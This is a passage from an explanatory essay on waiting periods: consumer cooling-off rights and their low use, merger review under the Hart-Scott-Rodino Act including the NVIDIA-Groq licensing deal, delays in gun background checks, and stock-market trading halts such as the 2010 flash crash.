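The American three-day rule for door-to-door sales also covers sales at the buyer's workplace or at a temporary site such as a hotel room or fairground, but not sales made entirely by phone or post. Borrowers have three days to cancel many loans secured on their main home, but not the mortgage they used to buy it. According to Sovern, the House of Representatives voted in 1968 for a waiting period instead, which would have made lenders disclose the terms three days before such a loan was agreed. Negotiators from the House and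 Senate replaced this with a right to cancel afterwards and gave no reason.

The European Union gives consumers 14 days to cancel most purchases made at a distance, such as online, or away from the seller's premises. From 19 June 2026, a 2023 directive also requires businesses that sell through a website or app to provide a clearly labelled online function for cancelling. This makes cancelling easier, but the buyer still has to initiate it.

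Australians have ten business days to cancel a purchase from a telemarketer, a door-to-door seller or someone who approached them in a public place, according to *Other rules that salespeople must follow* by the ACCC, the national competition and consumer regulator. The period starts on the first business day after the buyer signs or receives the agreement, and it lasts longer if the seller breaks certain rules.

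The lengths have little evidence behind them. Sovern found that American lawmakers chose three days more by feel than by any rigorous analysis.

### How rarely do buyers cancel?

In 2010, Sovern's research assistants phoned 1,875 businesses that probably had to offer a right to cancel. Of these, 200 (10.7%) agreed to answer questions, and 155 of those said they gave customers the required written notice. Most were home improvement contractors, and the rest were gyms. Together they had given out at least 162,546 notices.

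Among sellers who responded, 35% said their buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said 10% or more did.

The sellers answered from memory, and honest ones may have been more willing to talk, as Sovern acknowledges. The survey also gives every business equal weight. Even if 2% of buyers cancel on average, a contractor with ten customers will probably never have seen a cancellation, so a small business's answer of "never" can be weak evidence about how often buyers cancel.

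Older surveys also suggest that few consumers use the right, though. In a 1969 study of Connecticut's one-day right, only seven dealers said any customer had used it. In 1981 the FTC sponsored two surveys of its three-day rule. One questioned more than 1,400 consumers, including several hundred recent buyers, and found nobody who had used the right. The other asked executives of direct-selling companies, whose answers implied that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days. That figure may be too low, since 35% of the executives either didn't know of any cancellations or left them to distributors.

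The 1981 consumer survey also suggests that few buyers cancel because the cancellation period usually ends before they can try the product. More than 80% of buyers received the goods after the three days had ended, and only seven people said they were dissatisfied before delivery. Three days may still be long enough for buyers to regret accepting a sales pitch.

### Does it help to tell buyers aloud?

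Some sellers in Sovern's survey mentioned the right to cancel in conversation, while others disclosed it only in the contract. One seller admitted avoiding the subject because it might prompt a cancellation.

| Seller's report | Written notice only | Written and spoken notice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sellers | 51 | 106 |
| No buyer ever cancels | 53% | 27% |
| Fewer than 1% cancel, including none | 80% | 57% |

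Sovern suggests that people who don't read contracts may hear about the right only if the seller mentions it, and that the mention also makes cancelling feel acceptable. But the sellers chose whether to mention the right, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Part of the gap in the last row comes from how Sovern coded vague answers. Eleven sellers, all in the group that told buyers aloud, said something like "very few", which he counted as 1–5%. If they meant less than 1%, the 57% becomes about 67%. The difference in the share of sellers who never saw a cancellation doesn't depend on this coding and is unlikely to be due to chance.

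Even with spoken notice, only 14% of sellers reported that at least 5% of buyers cancelled.

### Victorians cancelled more often

A larger survey in the Australian state of Victoria found much more use of the right. *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009), a research paper from the government agency Consumer Affairs Victoria, reports phone interviews with 1,500 residents in 2008. About 8% had used a cooling-off right in the previous two years. Only 43% had signed or cancelled a contract that carried one, so nearly one in five of those who could have cancelled did so at least once. The share of contracts cancelled would be lower, because many people sign several in two years.

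Most of these cancellations (59%) involved gas or electricity contracts. A household that cancels a new energy contract stays with its old supplier and gives nothing up. The old supplier also has a reason to encourage the cancellation. One woman in the study signed with a door-to-door seller, then phoned her existing company, which beat the offer. Contractors and gyms don't face a previous supplier trying to win the customer back.

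Of the people who gave reasons for cancelling, 53% said that the deal was not competitive or would not benefit them, and 35% said that the seller had misled them or described the product badly. Only 12% mentioned pressure. This suggests that the right to cancel mostly gives people time to compare prices and check what they were told.

Many other buyers had doubts but kept the contract. About a quarter of all buyers had second thoughts, and the share was higher among those who bought at the door (37%) or from a telemarketer (49%). When interviewers asked why they hadn't cancelled, 23% said the cooling-off period had already ended, 16% hadn't thought of it and 9% felt it was too hard. Only 3% said they didn't know about the right to cancel.

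People seem to withdraw more readily before signing than after. Victorian retirement villages had to give buyers the documents at least 21 days before the contract, and none of the operators interviewed had ever seen a buyer cancel in the three days after signing. Builders said that 20–25% of customers pulled out during the 12 to 15 weeks of quotes and drawings before a contract. The comparison is rough, because those customers also learned about costs while they had time to think. But it is consistent with the ultimatum games, where a ten-minute wait before answering changed far more decisions than a day-long wait afterwards.

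### Why do doubtful buyers keep the contract?

One reason consumers don't cancel is that people value things more once they own them. In one experiment that Sovern describes, researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered a swap. About 90% of each group kept what they had, although they hadn't chosen it. Another experiment found a similar effect when people had only a restaurant coupon, so a buyer may become attached to a purchase before it arrives.

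People also dislike admitting that they chose badly, and tend to discard information that suggests they did. A couple in Victoria, Australia, bought an education programme for just over A$6,000 after hours of sales pressure. The wife argued with her husband for days about cancelling, but embarrassment and fear of another confrontation with the salesman stopped them. She also worried that her reasons wouldn't be good enough, although the law didn't require any.

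Others intend to cancel but never do, because they overestimate how much free time they will have. If such buyers sign because they think they can always cancel, the right makes them less cautious and benefits them very little. In Sovern's survey, 31% of sellers thought the right made customers more willing to buy, but 58% disagreed.

Sellers can add to this reluctance. Hoeppner (2012) argues in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* that a cooling-off right gives sellers an incentive to secure a commitment that outlasts the cancellation deadline. A small gift, for example, makes the buyer feel obliged to give something back. Hoeppner also cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who found that some sales organisations responded to cooling-off laws by having customers fill in the agreement themselves. People are more likely to stand by a decision they have written down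 themselves.

Some sellers discourage or delay customers who try to cancel. A dating agency in Victoria said that about three clients a month asked to cancel, but only one in three did so after a conversation. A company selling holiday vouchers told a customer who was about to be away from home for four weeks that he couldn't cancel until the paperwork arrived by post. He eventually got a refund after the state agency intervened.

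### What if the contract lapsed unless the buyer confirmed it?

Hoeppner proposes reversing the default, so that the law presumes buyers have withdrawn unless they confirm the purchase. He compares this with German law on minors, where a contract generally depends on the consent of a parent or guardian. Under his proposal, the buyer's future self would take the guardian's role. The idea predates behavioural economics. In 1970 the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, published a model law under which a sale away from the shop would bind buyers only if they affirmed it in writing.

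The most direct test is an experiment from Deakin University in Australia. The Consumer Action Law Centre (2016), a consumer group that favours replacing the right to cancel with an opt-in rule, commissioned the marketing professor Paul Harrison to compare the two. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports that people with a right to cancel kept their first choice even when an alternative was better by their own standards. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in.

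This is good evidence that buyers who don't cancel aren't necessarily satisfied. It is weaker evidence that a reversed default leads to better decisions, because inertia would then cause some people to lose a product they wanted, for instance when they miss an email. That mistake usually does less harm, since they can order again, while a buyer who forgets to cancel may owe thousands. But it could be serious if the product were home insurance and the house burned down before they bought it again.

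Anne Whitehouse, who represented face-to-face sales companies, objected in The New Daily's *‘Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us’* that callbacks would weaken competition because door-to-door and phone sales push prices down. She put complaints about door-to-door sales at "0.0004 per cent, about four in 10,000", but four in 10,000 is 0.04%, a hundred times higher. Complaints are also a poor guide to regret, because some of the unhappy Victorian buyers were too embarrassed to contact anyone.

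Consumers can also object to delay. A 1974 American law made home buyers wait at least 12 days between receiving certain cost information and completing the purchase. Sovern says a crowd at a Green Bay Packers football game surrounded Senator William Proxmire and chanted against the law. Congress later amended it. A confirmation rule causes less trouble if it covers only sales the customer didn't seek out, as the Australian proposal would.

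### Why neither rule is always better

Michel and Stenzel compared a right to return goods with what they call a mandatory cooling-off period, in which the buyer must confirm the purchase after a wait, much as Hoeppner proposes. They found that either rule can be better, because the choice of rule also affects prices.

Their model has a single seller, and customers who are sometimes keen on the product and sometimes not. Suppose an exercise bike is worth $100 to someone who is keen by the time it arrives and $40 to someone who isn't. Each is equally likely, so the bike is worth $70 on average. Because of projection bias, customers who are keen today expect too much and value it at $85, while the others expect too little and value it at $55. (These figures set α, the strength of the bias, at one half.)

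Without any rule, the seller can charge $55 and sell to everyone, or charge $85 and sell only to the keen half, who will lose $15 each on average. The higher price is more profitable if the bike is expensive to make.

If customers must confirm a month later, only those who are keen both times will pay $85. That is a quarter of customers instead of half, so the seller has more reason to cut the price to $55.

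With a right to return, customers decide whether to keep the bike after they learn how keen they are, so nobody keeps a bike that is worth less to them than its price. But because the bike can be returned, a keen customer will now pay up to $100, and the seller can raise the price.

The table applies their equations to 100 customers and shows the seller's most profitable price and the customers' total gain or loss in each case.

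| Cost of making a bike | No rule | Wait, then confirm | Right to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $55; gain $1,500 | $55; gain $1,500, but a month later | $70; gain $1,500 |
| $44 | $85; loss $750 | $55; gain $1,500 | $100; no gain or loss |
| $50 | $85; loss $750 | $85; loss $375 | $100; no gain or loss |

When the bike costs $20 to make, the wait only delays delivery, so customers are slightly worse off than with no rule. At $44 the wait is clearly best, because it leads the seller to cut the price. At $50 the wait no longer leads to a price cut, and the right to return is better because it at least prevents losses.

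In this model, researchers can use sales figures to judge whether a waiting period helps customers. Customers gain if sales rise, because the seller has cut the price, and also if sales fall, because fewer people are buying at a loss. If sales don't change, the wait has only delayed purchases.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that customers return the bike whenever they should, at no cost. The surveys suggest that many real buyers would not. Someone who pays $100 for a bike, loses interest and never returns it is $60 worse off if the bike is now worth $40 to them. Accounting for inertia would therefore make the right to return look worse.

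### Could few cancellations mean that the right works?

The right to cancel might have stopped hard selling so effectively that few buyers need to use it. The economist Fred McChesney raised this possibility in 1984, but thought it equally possible that there had been little dissatisfaction to begin with. Sovern doubts that such rare cancellations could deter a dishonest seller.

The cancellation rate would be low whether or not the rule worked, so a better sign is whether buyers still meet the behaviour it was supposed to stop. In Victoria they did, despite a ten-day right to cancel door-to-door and telephone sales, and about half of those who bought by telephone had second thoughts. The ACCC's *misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread* also reports that businesses frequently used high-pressure tactics and broke existing consumer rules. The regulator recommended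 higher penalties and an opt-in approach.

One of the 1981 surveys compared American states with and without a right to cancel telephone sales. In states with the right, 77% of buyers were very satisfied, compared with 70% elsewhere. The samples were small, and people in the states without such a law were slightly more likely to believe they could cancel, so the law probably doesn't explain the difference.

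Cancellations can still lead a seller to change its sales practices if enough buyers cancel. An Australian telecommunications company found that 20% of customers cancelled when its sales staff used the cooling-off right to talk them into signing. The cancellations cost the company money, so it told staff to stop, and the rate fell to 5%. This is a limited form of deterrence, since the sales tactic depended on the right to cancel.

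The rule may also have added little because many companies already let people cancel. Of the executives in the 1981 survey who knew their company's policy before the FTC rule, 81% said customers could cancel, usually with more than three days to do so. If so, the rule mattered mainly for customers of the remaining companies. However, dishonest sellers were the least likely to answer any of these surveys.

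### Do buyers abuse the right?

Opponents of the early laws expected mass cancellations. A lawyer for Amway, a direct-selling company, warned Congress of the "total destruction of our industry". Four decades later, 65% of the sellers in Sovern's survey said that the right to cancel had cost them nothing, and another 18% said it had cost them very little. When the FTC invited comments on its rule in 2009, only one merchant objected. He sold fresh fish, and he complained that buyers could cancel and keep the fish because he couldn't collect it for several weeks.

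Customers use return policies far more often than the right to cancel. American shops took back goods worth 8.8% of their sales in 2012, according to a retail industry survey that Sovern cites, and a 2008 report put online returns at about 7%. Both figures are old, and shop returns include unwanted gifts and some fraud. A shopper with a shirt that doesn't fit has a much clearer reason to act than someone waiting for a contractor to start work.

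Frequent cancellation can be legitimate, since online shoppers can't try on a shirt before buying it. Buyers abuse the right when they use it to borrow goods for free or to reserve something while they decide whether they want it. Estate agents in Victoria complained that experienced buyers signed contracts for several houses at once and used the three-day cooling-off period to choose among them, which kept the other houses off the market. Sellers could keep a small fee in such cases, but the agents rarely bothered to collect it. EU law deals with another form of overuse by making customers pay for lost value if they use goods more than is necessary to check them.

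A high refund rate can also be a sign of a bad product. A company that sold "wealth education" at Victorian seminars for A$3,000 to A$6,000 usually left its money-back guarantee in the small print. The one time it promoted the guarantee, about 70% of buyers asked for a refund.

### Stopping the money before it leaves

A right to cancel does little for consumers if the seller has disappeared with their money. The New Daily reports that Australian law therefore bars door-to-door and telephone sellers from taking payment during the ten-business-day cooling-off period. Consumer Affairs Victoria thought such a ban might deter traders who want to collect cash and vanish, but warned that these traders could also ignore it.

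Outright fraudsters will ignore any consumer rule, so some governments have let banks or the police delay the payment itself. The UK's Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 let a bank hold a payment for up to three extra business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Under Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025, the police can order banks to restrict a person's account, initially for up to 30 days, if they believe the person is about to send money to a scammer.

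These review periods avoid the main weakness of cooling-off rights, because the victim doesn't have to notice the fraud or act to stop it. They also delay only suspicious payments, whereas a compulsory wait for every transfer would inconvenience millions of people making ordinary payments such as rent.

But a hold may achieve little if the customer still trusts the scammer when it ends. Scammers often coach victims to insist that a payment is genuine, so a bank that only waits three days may still end up sending the money. The Singaporean law is meant to address this problem by letting the police act even when the victim refuses to believe them. To judge either power, researchers would need to know how many payments the banks and police stopped, and how many people paid the same scammer later or by another route.

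## Does a merger waiting period stop harmful deals?

The waiting period in American merger control is meant to give regulators time to examine a deal, rather than to let the companies cool down. A bank holds a suspicious payment for three days for the same reason. Almost fifty years of merger records help show what these reviews achieve.

A government can sue to break up a company after an illegal merger, but this is hard to do if the owners have already closed a factory, combined the computer systems and dismissed half the sales staff. According to Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger*, American companies used to merge with rivals quietly, hoping that officials would discover these "midnight mergers" too late to undo them. Senator Philip Hart complained in 1975 that officials learned of mergers only from the press and could easily miss any deal the Wall Street Journal missed. Even when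 the government could prove that a merger was illegal, legal principles often kept courts from reversing it, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report large deals to the FTC and the Department of Justice (DOJ) before completing them. The buyer and the seller usually both file, and the two agencies divide the work. The companies then wait 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is offering shareholders cash. Before that time runs out, either agency can issue a "second request" for more documents. The companies must then hand over the documents and wait up to another 30 days. To stop the deal, the agency still has to persuade a court.

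### What happened when smaller deals no longer had to wait

The act has always exempted small deals. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) attributes this to the agencies' limited resources, while Wollmann points to lawmakers' belief that only very large mergers could do enough harm to matter. The minimum size rose from $15 million to $50 million in 2001, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*.

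*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) used this change to study the rule's effect. It compared newly exempt deals with larger deals that companies still had to report, and separated mergers between firms in the same industry, which might be competitors, from all other mergers.

This adds a step to difference-in-differences. Suppose that mergers between competitors rise by 60 among the newly exempt deals and by 10 among the larger ones, while other mergers rise by 15 and 5. The estimated effect is (60 − 10) − (15 − 5) = 40. The second subtraction matters because any company with a newly exempt deal avoids a $45,000 filing fee and a month's wait. If companies only wanted to avoid the fee and the wait, other mergers should rise as well.

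Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) estimates that mergers between competitors rose by 324 a year. It counts 10,302 competitor mergers of this size from 1994 to 2011, which implies that there were roughly 80% more each year after the change than there would have been without it.

The agencies had blocked very few deals, so deals they would previously have blocked can explain only a small part of the increase. Most of the additional mergers must be ones that companies would not have attempted while they had to report them. Companies seem to have held back because they expected the government to object, whereas a fall in filings in the Korean divorce study would have suggested that couples found the wait a nuisance.

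The result stayed nearly the same when Wollmann left out deals above $150 million, which halved the comparison group, and when he left out software companies. Comparing deals just below $50 million with deals just above it would have been even more convincing, but companies tend to settle on round numbers. The data contain 293 deals at exactly $50 million but only 12 between $49.75 million and $49.95 million. The count of investigations is also partly an estimate. Wollmann couldn't see how many unreported deals the FTC investigated, so he doubled the DOJ's figure.

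More mergers between competitors don't necessarily mean higher prices or worse service, as Stapp (2019) objected in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. For example, two funeral homes 500 miles apart are in the same industry but don't compete for customers. The old rule may also have discouraged some harmless mergers, since rivals had more reason to fear a long investigation even if they expected to win.

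The study also can't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of notification, because the 2001 change removed both duties at the same time. If companies had to give notice but could close the next day, officials would know about every deal but would often have to undo mergers that had already closed. Wollmann puts more emphasis on notification, since he considers lack of information the main constraint on enforcement.

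### Dialysis clinics show the harm

Wollmann's later study of dialysis answers part of Stapp's objection. Patients with kidney failure need treatment several times a week, so they use a clinic near home. A town may have only two clinics, each worth $3–5 million. If one buys the other, the deal is tiny by national standards but leaves patients with no competing clinic nearby. Medicare, a public health insurance programme, sets most prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality.

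About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and companies had to report only about half of these changes. For each change, Wollmann calculated the increase in a standard index of market concentration, the sum of the squared market shares. A merger of firms with shares a and b raises the index by (a + b)² − a² − b², or 2ab. If ten firms each have 10% of a market, a merger of two adds 200 points. If the only two clinics in a town each have half the patients, their merger adds 5,000.

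The FTC rarely acted on reported deals when the index barely moved, but it forced the buyer to give up the clinic in almost 90% of the deals that would have created the most concentrated markets. It almost never acted on exempt deals, even when one owner ended up with every clinic in the area. Overall, exemption made enforcement about 90% less likely.

Patients did worse after exempt deals that greatly increased concentration. Survival rates fell 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share of patients hospitalized rose 4 points from 64%. Both had been stable before the deals, so the buyers do not seem to have picked clinics that were already getting worse.

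Wollmann estimates that requiring companies to report every dialysis deal would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the government $10 million. The benefit estimate comes from a model that puts a dollar value on each year of life, and the cost estimate leaves out companies' filing expenses. Even so, those expenses would have had to average about $1 million for each of the roughly 2,000 exempt clinic purchases to cancel out the benefit. The study is good evidence that review prevents harm in dialysis. Small deals probably matter less in industries with national markets.

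### More than 120 deals wait for each one challenged

In the year to September 2025, companies reported 2,006 deals. The agencies opened initial investigations into 9.7% of those they had the power to examine further, and made second requests in 41 cases, or 2.1%. They took action against 18 deals, including two that companies hadn't reported under the act. Five of the 18 went to court and five ended in a formal settlement. Companies restructured four others and abandoned the remaining four before a lawsuit.

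So more than 120 reported deals waited for each one that the agencies acted against. This ratio makes the rule look worse than it is, because it leaves out harmful deals that nobody proposed. A single review can also matter a great deal. In one of the cases, Edwards Lifesciences wanted to buy JenaValve, and the FTC said they were the only two companies running clinical trials of a device to treat a potentially fatal heart condition. A court blocked the deal, and the companies abandoned it.

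Most companies wait about a month, but a second request takes much longer. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's study of publicly known cases, found that these investigations averaged more than 12 months in 2025 and 9.1 months in the first half of 2026. Before 2015, the average was regularly under eight months. The two legal waiting periods add up to about 60 days, so most of the delay comes from collecting documents and from extensions companies negotiate with the agency.

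Of the 16 investigations in Akin's data that ended in the first half of 2026, 14 left the companies free to close their deals, seven of them after a settlement. Companies abandoned the other two deals. These counts don't show whether the abandoned deals were harmful, or were harmless and dropped because of nine months of uncertainty.

The agencies can also end the 30-day wait early if they see no problem. They stopped doing so in February 2021 and resumed in February 2025, according to the American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back*. The official figures below are for years ending in September.

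| Year | Deals reported | Second requests | Share of eligible deals | Waits ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,089 | 61 | 3.0% | 1,107 |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 3.0% | 861 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9% | 417 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% | 5 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 2.1% | 0 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 3.0% | 3 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1% | 265 |

If the agencies had kept to their earlier practice, they would probably have ended the wait early for about a thousand deals a year during the suspension. Those companies waited the full month even though the agencies had nothing left to find.

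Staff numbers may also limit what a review period can do. The table shows that the number of deals more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, but second requests rose by only 38%, then fell below their 2020 level in 2022. The additional deals may have been less worrying, or the agencies may not have had enough people to investigate more of them.

Making companies provide more information at the start can save reviewers time. In February 2025 the agencies introduced a longer form so that they could spot problems within the first 30 days. A federal court struck it down a year later, and the agencies went back to the old form, which they consider inadequate for modern mergers.

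### NVIDIA licenses a rival's technology and hires its engineers

Companies can also avoid the wait by choosing a type of deal the act doesn't cover. In December 2025 NVIDIA, the dominant supplier of AI chips, announced a deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, president and core engineers. The law firm HSF Kramer puts the price at $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion.

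Groq remained an independent company and could license the same technology to others. The FTC office that handles filings has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the act, and hiring people doesn't require a filing either. NVIDIA and Groq therefore did not file or wait.

Under an FTC rule, officials should disregard any arrangement designed to avoid notification and look at the substance of the deal. The agencies used the rule against Canon and Toshiba. In 2016 Toshiba needed money from the sale of its medical business before its financial year ended, which left no time for a review. Canon immediately paid $6.1 billion for options on the business, while a company created for the purpose held the voting shares until the review was over. Canon and Toshiba later paid $2.5 million each to settle the case.

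HSF Kramer argues that the Groq deal is different because nobody is holding shares for NVIDIA and no second step is planned. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal had already challenged part of this defence in a March 2026 letter to NVIDIA, arguing that Groq's technology is worth less to other customers now that the people who would have improved it work for NVIDIA. Both arguments could be right, since a deal can follow the filing rules and still weaken a competitor.

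Reuters reported in September 2026 that the DOJ was investigating whether NVIDIA had structured the deal to avoid scrutiny. NVIDIA called it "a prime example of the American system working as designed". The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* says the government could seek fines but is unlikely to make NVIDIA undo the deal. The maximum fine in 2025 was $53,088 a day, or about $19 million a year, around a thousandth of the deal's price. A fine that small would not deter a company that badly wanted to avoid a review.

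The structure may also have bypassed Groq's own investors. Two former stockholders are suing its directors for going ahead without a stockholder vote, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*.

It is too early to say how common such deals will become. In February 2026, Warren, Blumenthal and Senator Ron Wyden listed five similar deals by large technology companies. The agencies can still investigate these deals, but only after the engineers have changed employers, and a court can't easily send them back.

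### What if the reviewer says nothing?

If the agencies take no action within 30 days, the companies may close the deal. The act still lets the agencies sue later, but they would then have to try to undo a completed merger, which is the problem the wait was meant to prevent.

The American rule lets a merger proceed after the waiting period unless the agency acts. The opposite default, like the proposal that a sale should lapse unless the buyer confirms it, would let an overworked agency block a merger by ignoring it. Under the American rule, the agency can easily act by issuing a second request, so officials only have to identify which deals need investigation in the first month and can finish investigating them later.

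Gun sales, like mergers, can go ahead by default if the government doesn't act in time, but background checks leave less room to extend the deadline. A check normally takes minutes. If the FBI has given no answer after three business days, federal law lets the dealer complete the sale, as Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues (2024) explain in *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. The FBI can continue the check for up to 90 days, so it sometimes learns that a buyer was ineligible after he already has the gun.

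This happens thousands of times a year. The Center for American Progress reports that dealers had already sold the gun in at least 3,960 of the 4,240 late refusals in 2018. Everytown's *Close the Charleston Loophole* reports nearly 6,000 such sales between January and mid-November 2020. Giffords reports that the FBI asked federal agents to recover guns from at least 4,112 buyers in 2022. All three groups support stricter gun laws, but the last two figures come from the FBI. The true numbers may be higher, because nobody can count the ineligible buyers whose checks were never finished.

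The best-known case is the 2015 murder of nine worshippers at a Charleston church. The killer's criminal history barred him from buying a gun, but a problem with his records delayed the check, and the dealer sold him one when the three days were up. Some kinds of record take especially long to confirm. Giffords cites a government report that found nearly a third of refusals based on domestic violence misdemeanours took longer than three business days.

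Some places have changed the default or the deadline. In Washington State, a dealer can't hand over a gun until the check is complete, and Wisconsin allows five business days for handgun checks. Under a 2022 federal law, some checks on buyers under 21 can take up to ten business days, according to the DOJ.

These rules also delay people who are allowed to own a gun. Everytown's *Background Check Loopholes* estimated that nearly 600,000 checks would run past the deadline in 2020 and that at least 7,500 of the buyers, or about one in 80, would be ineligible. The case for holding these sales is still strong, because an eligible buyer usually loses little by waiting another week, while federal agents have to find an ineligible buyer who has received a gun and take it back.

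A longer deadline is not enough if reviewers can't keep up. Everytown attributes the 2020 backlog to the pandemic, when the number of checks rose by 43%. Suppose that 100 difficult checks arrive each day and the staff can finish 90. With a three-day deadline, the wait reaches three days after about a month, and then ten buyers a day get guns without a completed check. A ten-day deadline delays this by about two more months, after which ten buyers a day again get guns without a completed check. Under Washington's rule none of them would, but eligible buyers would wait longer and longer until the state hired more staff.

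## Do trading halts and speed limits calm automated markets?

Merger reviews take weeks because officials have to read documents. Exchanges impose much shorter waits on software as well as people, ranging from microseconds to the rest of the trading day.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%. The next year the financial industry adopted a circuit breaker, a rule that stops all trading when the market falls by a set amount, to give investors time to gather and assess information. According to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*, the circuit breaker stopped trading only once before 2020, in October 1997.

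Exchanges can also pause trading in a single stock. Some use speed bumps, which delay orders by microseconds or milliseconds. The table lists the main kinds of halt, as described by the stockbroker Stake, Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), Lee Yeon-woo's *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026) and Kasahara and Yamada's *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (2026).

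| Rule | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| US circuit breaker | Main index falls 7% or 13% | All trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| South Korean circuit breaker | Index falls 8% or 15% | All trading stops for 20 minutes, then a 10-minute auction |
| Both | Index falls 20% | The market closes for the day |
| South Korean "sidecar" (main market) | Index futures move 5% for a minute | Automated program trading in that direction stops for five minutes |
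| US single-stock pause | Price leaves a band, typically 5% either side of its recent average | Trading in that stock stops for five minutes |
| Tokyo single-stock pause | Price would jump by more than about 1.5–3% | Trading waits for matching orders; the permitted range widens every three minutes |

### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices dropped 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, investigated this "flash crash". MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a summary of their report.

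A mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the total volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of this size, in which the company used some manual trading and software that took price into account, had taken more than five hours.

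The 9% rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them with one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Those trades did almost nothing to absorb the sale, yet under the 9% rule they allowed the program to sell about 2,400 more contracts.

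By 2:45 p.m. offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level, and the price fell 1.7% in 15 seconds. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard stops trading when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points, then about 0.6%. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new price, and the E-mini soon began to recover.

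Buyers came back after the pause, even though the large seller kept selling. Its program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the remaining 40,000 or so in the next six minutes while prices were rising.

CME Group points out that the E-mini stopped falling when trading paused, while the stock market, which had no such safeguard, kept falling steeply. The comparison is useful because the two had moved almost together until then. But this is a single event described by the exchange that ran the safeguard, and the E-mini's price may have fallen far enough to attract buyers even without the pause.

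### Why it was worse when firms paused separately

Individual shares had a second crisis because many trading firms' own systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data or excessive losses. This was sensible for each firm, but many of the firms that normally offered to buy shares withdrew at about the same time, while sell orders kept arriving.

Some shares then traded for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% different from those a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. A market-wide halt avoids this problem because it stops sellers as well as buyers. The existing circuit breakers did not halt trading that day because the market never fell far enough to trigger them.

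The SEC responded by testing five-minute trading pauses for any large stock whose price moved 10% in five minutes. Price bands later replaced the trial.

### Single-stock pauses in Tokyo and New York

Stocks that get paused are already unusually volatile, so comparing them with other stocks reveals little about the effect of the pause. Kasahara and Yamada avoided this problem by using the Tokyo Stock Exchange's price limits, which are set in yen rather than as percentages. Suppose the limit is 30 yen for every share priced between 1,000 and 1,500 yen. A share at 1,000 yen can move 3% before a pause, but a share just below 1,500 yen can move only about 2%. Two similar companies can therefore have different chances of a pause only because their share prices differ.

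In data on the 500 most valuable companies from 2014 to 2021, pauses reduced later volatility and narrowed the gap between the prices at which people could buy and sell. The order records suggest that pauses help by giving new orders time to arrive. On 13 March 2020, for example, the first orders for Toyota shares implied a price of 5,850 yen, far below the limit. Trading started nine minutes later at 5,926 yen because new buy orders had arrived.

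The benefits were smaller for volatile stocks that had recently lost value, especially when the whole market was falling. Most of the pauses took place at the morning opening, so the study provides less evidence about interrupting trading already under way.

Hautsch and Horvath (2019), whose work Kasahara and Yamada discuss, found a less favourable result on the American exchange Nasdaq. Pauses there helped traders find the right price during the halt, but afterwards prices were more volatile and trading was harder. Their difference-in-differences design compared pauses with similar price moves before the rule existed, so other changes in the market could have affected the result. Both findings could also be right, because the rules differ. An American pause lasts a fixed five minutes and usually affects small, rarely traded stocks, while a Tokyo pause can end as soon as enough matching orders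 arrive.

### Halts when the news is bad

The flash crash reversed quickly because it came mostly from a temporary shortage of buyers. If investors are selling because companies are worth less, a halt can't restore the old price.

China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market reached both levels on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time within half an hour of opening. Regulators then dropped the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility and speculation.

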